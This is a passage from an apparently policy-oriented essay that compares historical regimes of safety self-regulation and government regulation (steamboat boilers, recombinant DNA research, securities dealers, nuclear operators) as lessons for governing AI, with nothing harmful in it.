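| Boiler inspection | Every six months, by opinion | Every year, with a pressure test, plus checks between inspections |
| Working pressure | No limit | At most 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler |
| Water supply | No rule | Enough at all times, whether or not the boat is moving |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful", but no licence | Examined and licensed for one year at a time |
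| Inspectors' income | Fees from the owners they inspected | Government salaries |

The pressure test was hydrostatic. Inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and raised the pressure above the level it would face in use. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure. The standard was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron at least a quarter of an inch thick, which inspectors tested at 165 pounds and allowed to run at 110. They set lower test and working pressures for weaker boilers.

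Inspectors could refuse a certificate, order repairs, or put one of the safety valves out of the crew's reach. Owners could appeal to one of nine supervising inspectors. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve faced a $200 penalty and up to eighteen months in prison. This scheme had all four parts of a concrete proposal.

Under the act, owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspections, depending on the size of the boat, although Langlois and colleagues write that the act made government pay. The money went to the customs collector rather than to the inspectors, who received a fixed salary and lost their posts if they took anything else. Inspectors therefore no longer depended on the owners for their income, which probably mattered more than who bore the cost.

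Steamboat owners helped shape the act, with mixed results. Western owners wanted a better inspection system, and many supported licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suspect that licensing let owners pass on some of the cost of training, or stopped rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified men. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

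The supervising inspectors met every year to set rules for their staff. They also collected evidence from experienced people about what caused explosions and whether the law needed changing. The Treasury passed this evidence on to Congress. But the main numbers were in the statute, so Congress had to pass another act when it later set the maximum pressure at 150 pounds.

### Deaths before and after the acts

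Langlois and colleagues estimate how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers each year, so we can compare the danger over time. The table below averages their yearly rates, leaving out 1838 because the first act took effect partway through that year.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before either act | 3.5 | 27 |
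| 1839–1852, under the first act | 0.93 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860, under the second act | 0.23 | 2.8 |

Explosions had been getting rarer since the 1820s as craftsmen improved boilers and engines, so the apparent success of both acts in these averages could partly reflect that trend. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for the trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, they found a statistically significant effect for the 1852 act but not for the 1838 act. Their main estimates imply that the 1852 act reduced explosions by about 65% and deaths by about 83%, compared with what would have happened without it. The figure for deaths is less reliable, because a single explosion can account for most of a year's deaths.

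The second act may deserve somewhat less credit than this. Better pumps, which kept feeding the boilers while a boat was stopped, had spread in the years before 1852, and glass gauges had become practical around 1850. Langlois and colleagues looked for a similar break in 1848 and in 1850 and found none, which is some evidence that the act made a difference. They also projected the earlier trend forward and found that the actual rate of explosions was less than a quarter of the projected rate in 1853, but more than half of it by 1860. The act may have brought forward improvements that would have come eventually.

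Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research did more for safety than federal rules. This is possible, especially given the wide circulation of the 1849 report, but their statistical model doesn't measure research, so it cannot separate its effect from the other causes of the long decline.

By the same figures, explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people in the fourteen years between the acts, from 1839 to 1852. If the later rules had prevented only half of these deaths, they would have saved more than 700 people. Congress could not have required good glass gauges in 1838, but pressure tests, salaried inspectors and licences for engineers did not depend on any invention of the 1840s.

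Passing the weak act of 1838 may still have been better than passing nothing. The act seems to have done little good, but there is little sign that it delayed a better one. People began complaining about it almost immediately, and its failures gave reformers specific things to fix.

### Factory boilers and the engineers' code

The 1852 act applied to passenger steamers but exempted ferries and tugs, and it did not cover factory boilers. *Boiler Explosions*, an 1869 article in Scientific American, estimated that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and described state inspection as so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing". A contributor to the magazine had recommended a system like the steamboat law as the best way to prevent other explosions. Factories went without effective rules for decades, even though there were concrete rules available to copy.

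Boiler explosions continued. Babcock & Wilcox's *Steam* (1889) reports 170 in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, and 198 in 1887. The company made boilers and had a commercial reason to stress the danger of ordinary designs, but explosions were clearly also happening away from the rivers.

Engineers had begun to write standards by then. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880, issued a code for testing boilers in 1884. According to the trade magazine Design World, the code and other developments began to change how people designed and built boilers, but accidents continued. In 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The public outcry led to the Massachusetts boiler rules of 1907.

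Accounts differ on who wrote the Massachusetts boiler rules. Design World credits ASME with drafting rules that the legislature then endorsed, and dates the law to 1908. The more common account is that the state created a board in 1907 to write them. If Design World is right, engineers supplied the text, but only after a disaster had made the state willing to impose it. Either way, Massachusetts had binding rules several years before ASME produced its national boiler code in 1914 and 1915.

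Other states wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. This gave manufacturers a reason to want a single standard, even though many in industry had objected to any regulation as government overreach. The ASME code provided one, with common requirements for materials, construction and safety valves. Industry had less need for a national code before the states began to regulate, so this is a poor example of engineers agreeing on rules without government involvement.

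States gave the ASME code legal force by adopting it by reference, so they require boilers to meet the code instead of writing their own technical rules. State inspectors enforce that requirement, but the society still owns the text. Its committees, which include manufacturers, users, insurers and inspectors, invite public comments on proposed changes and vote on the changes. They now publish a new edition every two years. Engineers can therefore change a pressure formula without a new act of Congress, which the 1852 law would have required. The European Union's AI Act similarly leaves much technical detail to standards bodies.

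A drawback of this arrangement is that some of the people who write the code work for companies that must follow it. A state can limit their power by adopting one named edition and reviewing each new one before accepting it, but its rules may then become outdated. Accepting every future edition automatically keeps the rules current but lets a private committee change them.

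## Recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1980

Congress's 1838 steamboat law left out much of what engineers had already learned about boilers. By contrast, when biologists proposed safety rules for their own recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, the agency that funded most of that research adopted their proposal the next day. Congress never passed a law regulating the research.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA with enzymes that can leave "sticky" ends, which attach to other pieces with matching ends. They then join the piece they want to study to a *vector*, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry), which takes it into a host cell. When the host multiplies, it also copies the foreign DNA.

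The usual host was the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. Researchers feared that a laboratory bacterium might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin, or genes from a cancer-causing virus.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment of this kind in 1971, using DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the biologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed inserting the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and was responsible for its rules on this research, so his account is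 well informed but not neutral.

### The voluntary pause and the Asilomar conference

At a research conference in June 1973, scientists learned that colleagues had used a new enzyme to splice two plasmids together, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. Berg became its chairman. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee acknowledged that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

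Protests followed, but researchers everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter also asked NIH's director to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. NIH set one up later that year.

The government was involved even before the letter. The National Science Foundation and NIH's National Cancer Institute had jointly funded a smaller safety conference in 1973. A foundation official also sat in on the meeting where Berg's committee planned the pause.

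In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, at a meeting funded by NIH and the National Science Foundation. Most worked at universities and public laboratories, and only a handful came from companies such as Merck and General Electric. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told them that the public would insist on a say and that laboratories could face lawsuits if someone was hurt. One suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish writing the rules themselves. They were therefore drafting under the threat of outside intervention, although no bill was yet before Congress.

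The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg put it to a vote on the last morning. Four or five people voted against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen. The new NIH committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the research should resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. It sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. At the lowest level, workers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke. At the highest, they had to shower on leaving a sealed laboratory. The statement ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous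 organisms. It also recommended starting with strict standards and adjusting them as knowledge improved.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

NIH spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines. It held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the final version on 23 June. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed both a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, in case one failed.

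The four levels of physical containment ran from P1, standard good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility for the most dangerous work. P2 and P3 laboratories needed progressively more safeguards, such as safety cabinets and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building.

Biological containment meant using bacteria and vectors that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used the ordinary laboratory strain *E. coli* K12 with suitable vectors. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the vector genetically and show in laboratory tests that the foreign genes would hardly ever survive elsewhere. EK3 systems also had to pass tests in animals and other natural environments.

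The required levels depended on where the foreign DNA came from. In a "shotgun" experiment, researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the mixture of fragments, so they could not know in advance which genes they were transferring. Such experiments needed the following levels:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates, adult tissue | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |
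| Other mammals and birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, adult tissue | P2 and EK2 |
| Plants that are not toxic or diseased | P2 and EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |

A university researcher who wanted to find a particular chicken gene through a shotgun experiment would need a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system that the director of NIH had certified. By January 1977 he had certified only three systems: a weakened strain of *E. coli* with either of two plasmids, and one modified virus. In the grant application, the researcher would have to estimate the hazards, describe the precautions and certify that the right facilities were available. A biohazard committee at the university would check the laboratory, and NIH's scientific reviewers would check the researcher's assessment of the risk.

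If the researcher first purified the chicken gene until it made up at least 99% of the DNA, and had evidence that no harmful genes were present, the requirement would fall one step, to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If the researcher instead did the shotgun experiment, isolated the bacteria carrying the gene and showed that they were free of harmful genes, further work on those bacteria would need only P2 with EK1.

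The guidelines also listed experiments that nobody was to attempt yet. These included making bacteria with genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin, and deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.

NIH therefore had a fully concrete proposal. The guidelines specified what to assess, what level of containment the assessment required, and who would check. A researcher who broke them could lose funding.

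### Grants and the gap for companies

The guidelines had force because most academic biologists needed NIH money, though NIH could not fine or imprison anyone under them. By January 1977, several other federal funders, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had said they would apply the same rules. A company that paid for its own research had no federal funding to lose, so its compliance was voluntary. A similar gap appeared decades later in the screening of DNA orders.

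Accounts differ on how far private laboratories were required to follow the NIH guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to make them comply. But Singer wrote at the time only that she expected extensive voluntary compliance, and members of Congress spent two years trying to extend the guidelines to companies. They would have had little need to if other agencies were already enforcing the guidelines there. Many companies later chose to submit their work to NIH for approval.

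Even among its own grantees, NIH relied heavily on researchers and universities to report problems. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not certified. They had destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid, but NIH learned of the breach only when a journalist called. *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 Harvard Crimson article by Chira, reports that an alleged violation at Harvard came to light only after a local citizen complained to NIH. Later reports found that the researcher had essentially followed the guidelines, although he lacked NIH approval for the experiments.

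### The dispute in Cambridge

In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, led a campaign to ban recombinant DNA research in the city, which is home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After public meetings that summer, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months, and set up a citizens' board to study the question.

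The board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, and the council agreed in February 1977. The city also had its own biohazards committee as a check on the universities. Many Harvard professors resented the delay, and workers in one Harvard laboratory complained that researchers in California had made a discovery they could have pursued themselves. But the city's decision gave the guidelines a kind of public approval that the vote at Asilomar could not. A White House official told Chira that Cambridge seemed to have found a compromise people could live with, and that he would hate to see a federal law override it.

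Without the guidelines, the board would have had to invent its own safety rules or choose between a ban and no control. This is some of the best evidence in the episode for having a concrete proposal early, even though Cambridge was not consulted on the guidelines.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest, which would have set temporary national rules that overrode local ones. Senator Edward Kennedy's 1977 bill went much further. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a *Reason* magazine article hostile to the bill, describes a federal commission that would have licensed and inspected laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day.

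Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee on health, reviewed the 1977 bills in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo on a later bill. He wrote that Congress, the White House and NIH all agreed that the NIH guidelines should be the safety standard and should apply to everyone. They argued mostly about how to administer the guidelines. According to Zimmerman, many amendments on minor procedures slowed the bills in committee until they stalled, and many scientists misunderstood what the law would do.

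The most bitter argument was over federal preemption, or whether a national law should override state and local laws. After its experience with Cambridge, Harvard lobbied hard for a single national standard. It and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Kennedy and environmental groups wanted local governments to be free to set stricter rules.

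Scientists also turned against the legislation. Reason reports that by April 1977, Berg, Cohen and others who had first warned of the danger thought they had greatly overstated it. In June, 137 people at the annual conference that had asked for a safety committee in 1973 signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Kennedy postponed action on the bill in September. *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (McElheny, 2015) adds that rivalry between committee chairmen helped kill the House bill.

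Zimmerman's memo described a simpler replacement bill that would have applied the containment rules to everyone, including companies, for two years. The health secretary could have inspected laboratories, suspended grants, imposed a $5,000 penalty or asked a court to stop an experiment. He could also have revised the rules or exempted research that posed no significant risk. Local governments could have set stricter rules only if these were necessary to protect health or the environment. Fredrickson called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed", but it did not become law either.

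Senators Kennedy and Adlai Stevenson III also asked the health secretary to impose the guidelines on companies under an existing law against communicable disease. The department's lawyers advised that this might exceed his authority.

### Relaxing the rules

The evidence that changed scientists' minds concerned one laboratory strain, *E. coli* K12. It does not usually establish itself in a healthy gut, and two British researchers had presented data at Asilomar suggesting that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One of the working groups had also considered such evidence, but the conference moved too fast for anyone to reflect on it properly. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of K12 turning into an epidemic germ.

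NIH's revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They eased the requirements for work with *E. coli* and gave universities more responsibility for enforcement. NIH kept revising them every few months.

A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth told Chira that NIH wanted to soften the standards before Congress could write them into law. NIH denied this, saying that its proposals predated the bills then before Congress. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that NIH had no research programme to find out how dangerous the experiments were. No epidemic followed, which is consistent with the relaxation being safe. That doesn't show whether the original rules prevented anything, because the danger may never have existed.

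### Did the experts prevent a bad law?

Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines instead of a law because NIH could revise them easily and scientists would accept them more readily. The guidelines did prove easy to revise, and NIH relaxed them less than three years after issuing them. A commission with licences and inspectors, like the one Kennedy wanted, might have been slower to give up its powers.

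It is harder to show that the guidelines prevented such a law. They weakened the case for one by putting most of the research under some control, but the new evidence, the universities' lobbying and the quarrel over preemption may have mattered as much. A law might also have been flexible, since the two-year bill would have kept the rules easy to change while applying them to companies. Fredrickson's support for that bill suggests that he did not think the guidelines were enough by themselves.

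Susan Wright, a historian of science, is more critical in *Molecular Politics*. She argues that Asilomar set the pattern for later policy by treating the problem as a technical one, with biomedical researchers central to solving it, and that this approach suited leading scientists and industry. In explaining how the bills failed, she describes biomedical research itself as an "affected industry" defending its interests against regulation.

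The record of the conference supports much of this. Berg decided whom to invite, and the participants mostly discussed how to contain experiments. The final statement left the problems of large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture for later. The group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely by themselves, and asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later objected that NIH had a conflict of interest in regulating research it also funded.

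Yet the narrow membership does not seem to have produced lax rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, complained that hardly anyone at Asilomar had experience handling dangerous germs. More such people might have persuaded the others that K12 was fairly safe, and the first rules might then have been looser. Excluding the public probably harmed the scheme's acceptance more than its technical quality. In 1978 the health secretary added lay members to the NIH committee. Fredrickson had doubted that they would understand the science, but he came to support the change when he saw it ease the political tension.

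The historian Sheldon Krimsky suggested that the organisers of Asilomar could have invited nominations from health organisations and sought advice from environmental groups, but admitted that they might have lost control of the issues by doing so. With more people and a wider agenda, the conference might well have ended without an agreement, and NIH would have had no scheme to adopt the next day.

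## Self-regulation of securities brokers, from the 1930s to FINRA

The biologists' safety rules mainly bound researchers who needed NIH's money. American securities dealers had a similar problem in the 1930s. They had written rules for their trade but no safe way to pressure firms that stayed out. Congress gave them one in 1938, on condition that a government agency could overrule them. This led to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to make and enforce rules for its members. Several proposals for AI copy this arrangement, including one for a standards body from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

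### Private rules and their limits

New York's stockbrokers had made their own rules since 1792, when 24 of them agreed on a minimum commission and promised to favour one another in business. That agreement grew into the New York Stock Exchange, which was still run much like a private club in the 1930s. In a speech to member firms, William O. Douglas (1938), chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled that some members had asked for an independent, paid president as early as 1914. Others had wanted firms to file regular financial statements, to reduce customers' risk from a broker's insolvency. The exchange agreed to a paid president only in 1938, under pressure from Douglas. By then the ruin of Richard Whitney, a former exchange president, had strengthened the case for reform. According to the SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the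 SEC*, Whitney had 31 loans totalling more than $8 million from others on Wall Street.

The exchange's rules did not cover the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with customers and with each other. *Time* put the number of active dealers in this market at about 9,000 in 1938. *Self-Regulation and the Maloney Bill* (1938), an industry memorandum, explains that trade associations had promoted ethical standards but left the states to police the worst firms. The main obstacle to doing more was antitrust law, because almost any rule competitors enforced on each other might violate it.

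The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 removed that obstacle for a while. It let industries write codes of fair competition that were exempt from antitrust law, and the Investment Bankers Association took the lead in writing one for investment banking. Once the president approved the code, it bound every investment banking firm, whether or not the firm had agreed to it. The Supreme Court struck down the Act in 1935, after the industry had run its code for about eighteen months.

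The SEC, which Congress had created in 1934 to oversee the stock exchanges, urged the bankers to continue voluntarily. The bankers' lawyers thought a voluntary scheme would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but only after long and expensive litigation. They advised firms not to risk it.

James Landis, then chairman of the SEC, asked an industry committee to draw up an "idealistic" plan that ignored existing law and politics. He thought it would be easier to fit the plan to the law, or the law to the plan, once they had something concrete to discuss. The committee proposed that members give trade discounts only to each other and exclude outsiders from syndicates, the groups of firms that sell a new issue of securities together. It accepted that firms could appeal to the SEC or the courts against any punishment. This process was close to what advocates of industry-first drafting have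 in mind, except that a regulator had asked for the plan.

The SEC and the committee concluded that Congress would not pass the necessary law then. The committee removed the restrictions on dealing with outsiders and launched a voluntary body, the Investment Bankers Conference, which soon had 1,671 members. The Conference could standardise practices and settle complaints, but it had no enforcement powers.

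### Drafting the Maloney Act

In October 1937 the SEC's staff began drafting a law for the over-the-counter market. The Conference offered recommendations, but the SEC preferred to write down its own ideas first. It discussed the first drafts with the Conference's lawyers, mainly to settle the antitrust questions, and sent a later draft to seven trade associations in December. Senator Francis Maloney introduced the bill on 18 January 1938, a few days before the industry's governing bodies were due to discuss it. They proposed amendments on 26 January, and two days later the SEC's staff described the changes they had made in response. In May the Investment Bankers Association of America's *Statement and Resolution on the Maloney Bill* (1938) still warned of unfavourable results unless Congress amended certain sections.

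In a memorandum to President Roosevelt, Douglas (1938) compared the bill with having the SEC regulate each dealer directly. He wrote that direct regulation would be "a stupendous task" because the dealers were scattered and unorganised. He estimated that supervising an industry body would cost the SEC no more than $50,000 in the first year and probably never more than $100,000 a year, a small fraction of the cost of direct regulation. He also warned that regulating the exchanges could not succeed if traders could move to a largely unregulated market. Roosevelt agreed that supervised self-regulation was preferable.

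In earlier testimony, which he repeated in a speech to the stock exchanges' member firms, Douglas had said that the exchanges would take the lead in policing their members and government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded and ready but, he hoped, never used. The memorandum to Roosevelt suggests that this threat was weaker in the over-the-counter market. The SEC could have asked Congress for full control but plainly did not want it.

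### What the Act gave and demanded

In June 1938, Congress passed *An Act To provide for the establishment of a mechanism of regulation*, usually called the Maloney Act, which allowed associations of dealers to register with the SEC. To register, an association had to be able to enforce its rules and had to admit any over-the-counter dealer without a record of serious offences, although the SEC could allow limits based on region or type of business. Its rules had to aim at preventing fraud and unreasonable charges, and they could not fix prices, commissions or minimum profits.

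The SEC had a good deal of control over those rules. A change took effect 30 days after the association filed it, unless the SEC objected, and the SEC had to object if the change did not meet the Act's conditions. It could strike out an existing rule after a hearing. It could also rewrite the rules on a few subjects, including discipline and the choice of officers, if the association refused to.

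An association had to bring specific charges against a member, hear the defence and keep a record. A punished member had 60 days to appeal to the SEC, and the penalty did not apply until the SEC decided. The SEC could uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty. If an association failed to enforce its own rules, the SEC could suspend or end its registration, and it could remove officers who had wilfully neglected enforcement.

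In return, the association could forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than they gave the public. Suppose a member sells a bond to the public at $100 and to other members at $98. A member who buys it can resell it to the public for a $2 profit, while an outsider has to pay $100 and makes nothing at the public price. A dealer who depended on such trades would find it hard to stay out, even though the Act did not require anyone to join. The Act also overrode any conflicting federal law then in force, which gave the discount rule the antitrust protection that the voluntary plan had lacked.

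An SEC commissioner, Mathews (1938), in *A Discussion of the Maloney Act Program*, took pains to distinguish the new system from the old code. The voluntary Conference fell between the two:

| | Code under the 1933 Act | Investment Bankers Conference | Association under the Maloney Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to follow its rules | Every investment banking firm | Nobody, in practice | Members |
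| Cost of staying out | No trade discounts or place in syndicates | None | No trade discounts, if the rules said so |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, loss of registration, prosecution | None | Censure, fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Appeal | To the code's government administrator | Not needed | To the SEC, then the courts |

Mathews told the bankers in October 1938 that, as far as he knew, no existing organisation would qualify for registration without changes. The Investment Bankers Association preferred to remain an advocate for its members, and the Conference would have had to rewrite much of its rulebook, so a joint committee of the two groups was designing a new body with help from SEC staff. The SEC registered it in August 1939 as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). According to Maloney (1939), in *Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Security Markets*, the SEC had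 reservations about some of the NASD's rules, and many people had hoped the NASD would take on more responsibility.

### The missing odd eighths

In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic market that it both owned and regulated. Dealers called market makers each displayed a *bid*, the price at which they would buy a stock, and a higher *ask*, the price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best bid and the best ask was a cost to investors, and competition among dealers was supposed to keep it small.

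Dealers quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that quotes ending in odd eighths, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8, were almost entirely missing for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. Without odd eighths, the gap between the best bid and the best ask could not be smaller than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the ask and immediately sold them at the bid would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were an eighth. Christie and Schultz suggested that dealers might be implicitly colluding.

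The SEC (1996) investigated for almost two years, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls. It found that dealers followed an unwritten convention. A dealer whose own bid and ask differed by 75 cents or more, as they did for most stocks, was supposed to quote only in even eighths. Before May 1994, more than 90% of the roughly 1,900 domestic stocks priced above $10 on Nasdaq's main list fit this pattern. About two-thirds of the 100 most active stocks had differences this wide, and dealers quoted them in odd eighths less than 1.6% of the time.

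Traders who narrowed the gap received harassing phone calls, and some dealers refused to trade with them. Yet on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. This is strong evidence that the pattern on Nasdaq was artificial. The Justice Department found no sign that all the dealers had expressly agreed to the convention, but the SEC concluded that it harmed investors either way.

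By 1990, the NASD knew enough to investigate. Its trading committee discussed the convention that June and decided to leave the matter to a trade association. In 1992, a senior executive described the missing odd eighths in a memorandum and recommended protecting dealers from harassment when they offered better prices. His superiors received the memorandum, but the NASD still did not investigate.

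Market makers had a lot of influence inside the NASD. Member firms always held a majority on its board, and market makers dominated the committee that proposed trading rules. Managers asked firms to rate the examiners who inspected them. In New York, a committee drawn largely from market-making firms delayed membership applications from firms that were likely to use an automatic system market makers disliked, which handled small orders. The Maloney Act had barred the NASD from writing rules that fixed prices, but this did little to stop a custom that its members enforced by telephone.

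Government supervision had not prevented the problem either, and the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. In 1963 an official study had already described dealers who shared information about customers' trades, failed to honour their quotes and set wide spreads by committee. Until Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975, the agency could do little to a failing self-regulator except end its registration or use its power over rules. Ending the NASD's registration would have left the SEC to police thousands of dealers alone, so the threat probably did little to deter ordinary failures.

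Publicity had some effect before any penalty did. After the study by Christie and Schultz became widely known in May 1994, some dealers began to quote prices in odd eighths. Among stocks priced above $10, the share with dealer spreads below 75 cents rose from about 12% to about 22% by July 1995.

### The reforms and FINRA

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The NASD had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and moved regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries. It now agreed to put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary cases, protect its regulatory staff from members' commercial interests, and create an audit trail of each order from receipt to execution. It also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

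As well as seeking better governance, the SEC had proposed rules requiring dealers to show the public the better prices they offered on systems such as Instinet, and to display customers' orders that improved on the dealer's quote. Such rules make a convention like the one on Nasdaq harder to maintain, even if the self-regulator is slow to act.

In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms, forming the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By then the NASD no longer owned Nasdaq, which removed one of its main conflicts of interest. FINRA is a private organisation, but the SEC supervises it under an amended version of the Maloney Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Registered securities associations*. Firms used to join because of commercial pressure, but since 1983 federal law has required membership for nearly all firms that deal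 in securities with the public.

### Who went first

Much of the NASD's design predated the law that made it possible. Dealers had tested a code for eighteen months and written a plan for a permanent body before the SEC drafted its bill. This experience probably helped produce a law that was cheap for government to administer and left the detailed rules easy to change. The history therefore supports having a concrete proposal first and, less strongly, having industry write it.

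This history gives almost no support to keeping government out. The code needed the president's approval, Landis asked for the plan that followed, and the SEC wrote the bill. Dealers could agree on standards and settle disputes without a statute, but they needed one to withhold discounts from outsiders without risking an antitrust case. Only a statute could give the SEC power to hear appeals and change the association's rules.

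The close cooperation may also have left a gap in the law. The groups that discussed the SEC's December draft were all dealers' associations. Mathews said no part of the Act had received more careful thought than its safeguards against control by any one group within the industry. The Act accordingly guaranteed members fair representation in running the association, but it reserved no seats for investors.

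## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and chemical makers after Bhopal

Securities dealers needed a new law before they could safely enforce rules on one another. American nuclear operators and chemical makers each set up a safety programme without a new law, after an accident damaged the reputation of their whole industry. Many observers regard the nuclear programme as a success. Economists who studied the chemical programme found that its members cut pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. Industry ran both programmes, so industry control alone can't explain the difference.

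Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of the nuclear programme and is based on more than a hundred interviews. Rees depicts safety practices before 1979 as appalling and credits much of the later improvement to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators fund and govern themselves. The book's title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could ruin every operator.

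### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of a reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. A federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), already regulated the plant. The Kemeny Commission found serious faults in the NRC's licensing and inspections, and evidence that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

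The Kemeny Commission also thought that the NRC's rules had led operators to equate compliance with safety. The NRC concentrated on parts classed as "safety-related", and the operator made the initial classification. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve did not count because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve did not count because the relief valve was in front of it. The NRC would not ordinarily have inspected either one. The rule left out parts that mattered to safety, even though industry had helped to apply it.

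The Kemeny Commission's first recommendation called for a new regulatory agency to prescribe strict standards, and for the industry to also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, quotes this passage and says INPO was founded two months afterwards, in December 1979. The operators were hardly acting before government, since they already needed its permission to run their reactors and a presidential commission had asked them to set up such a programme.

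### How INPO inspects and grades plants

INPO's president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives. INPO developed its own inspections within a few years of its founding. The oil spill commission described how these inspections worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

Each site had a major inspection every two years, usually by about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators deal with problems on a simulator and, where possible, watched the real plant start up or shut down. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want staff to treat safety as ticking boxes,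 much the same habit the Kemeny Commission had criticised.

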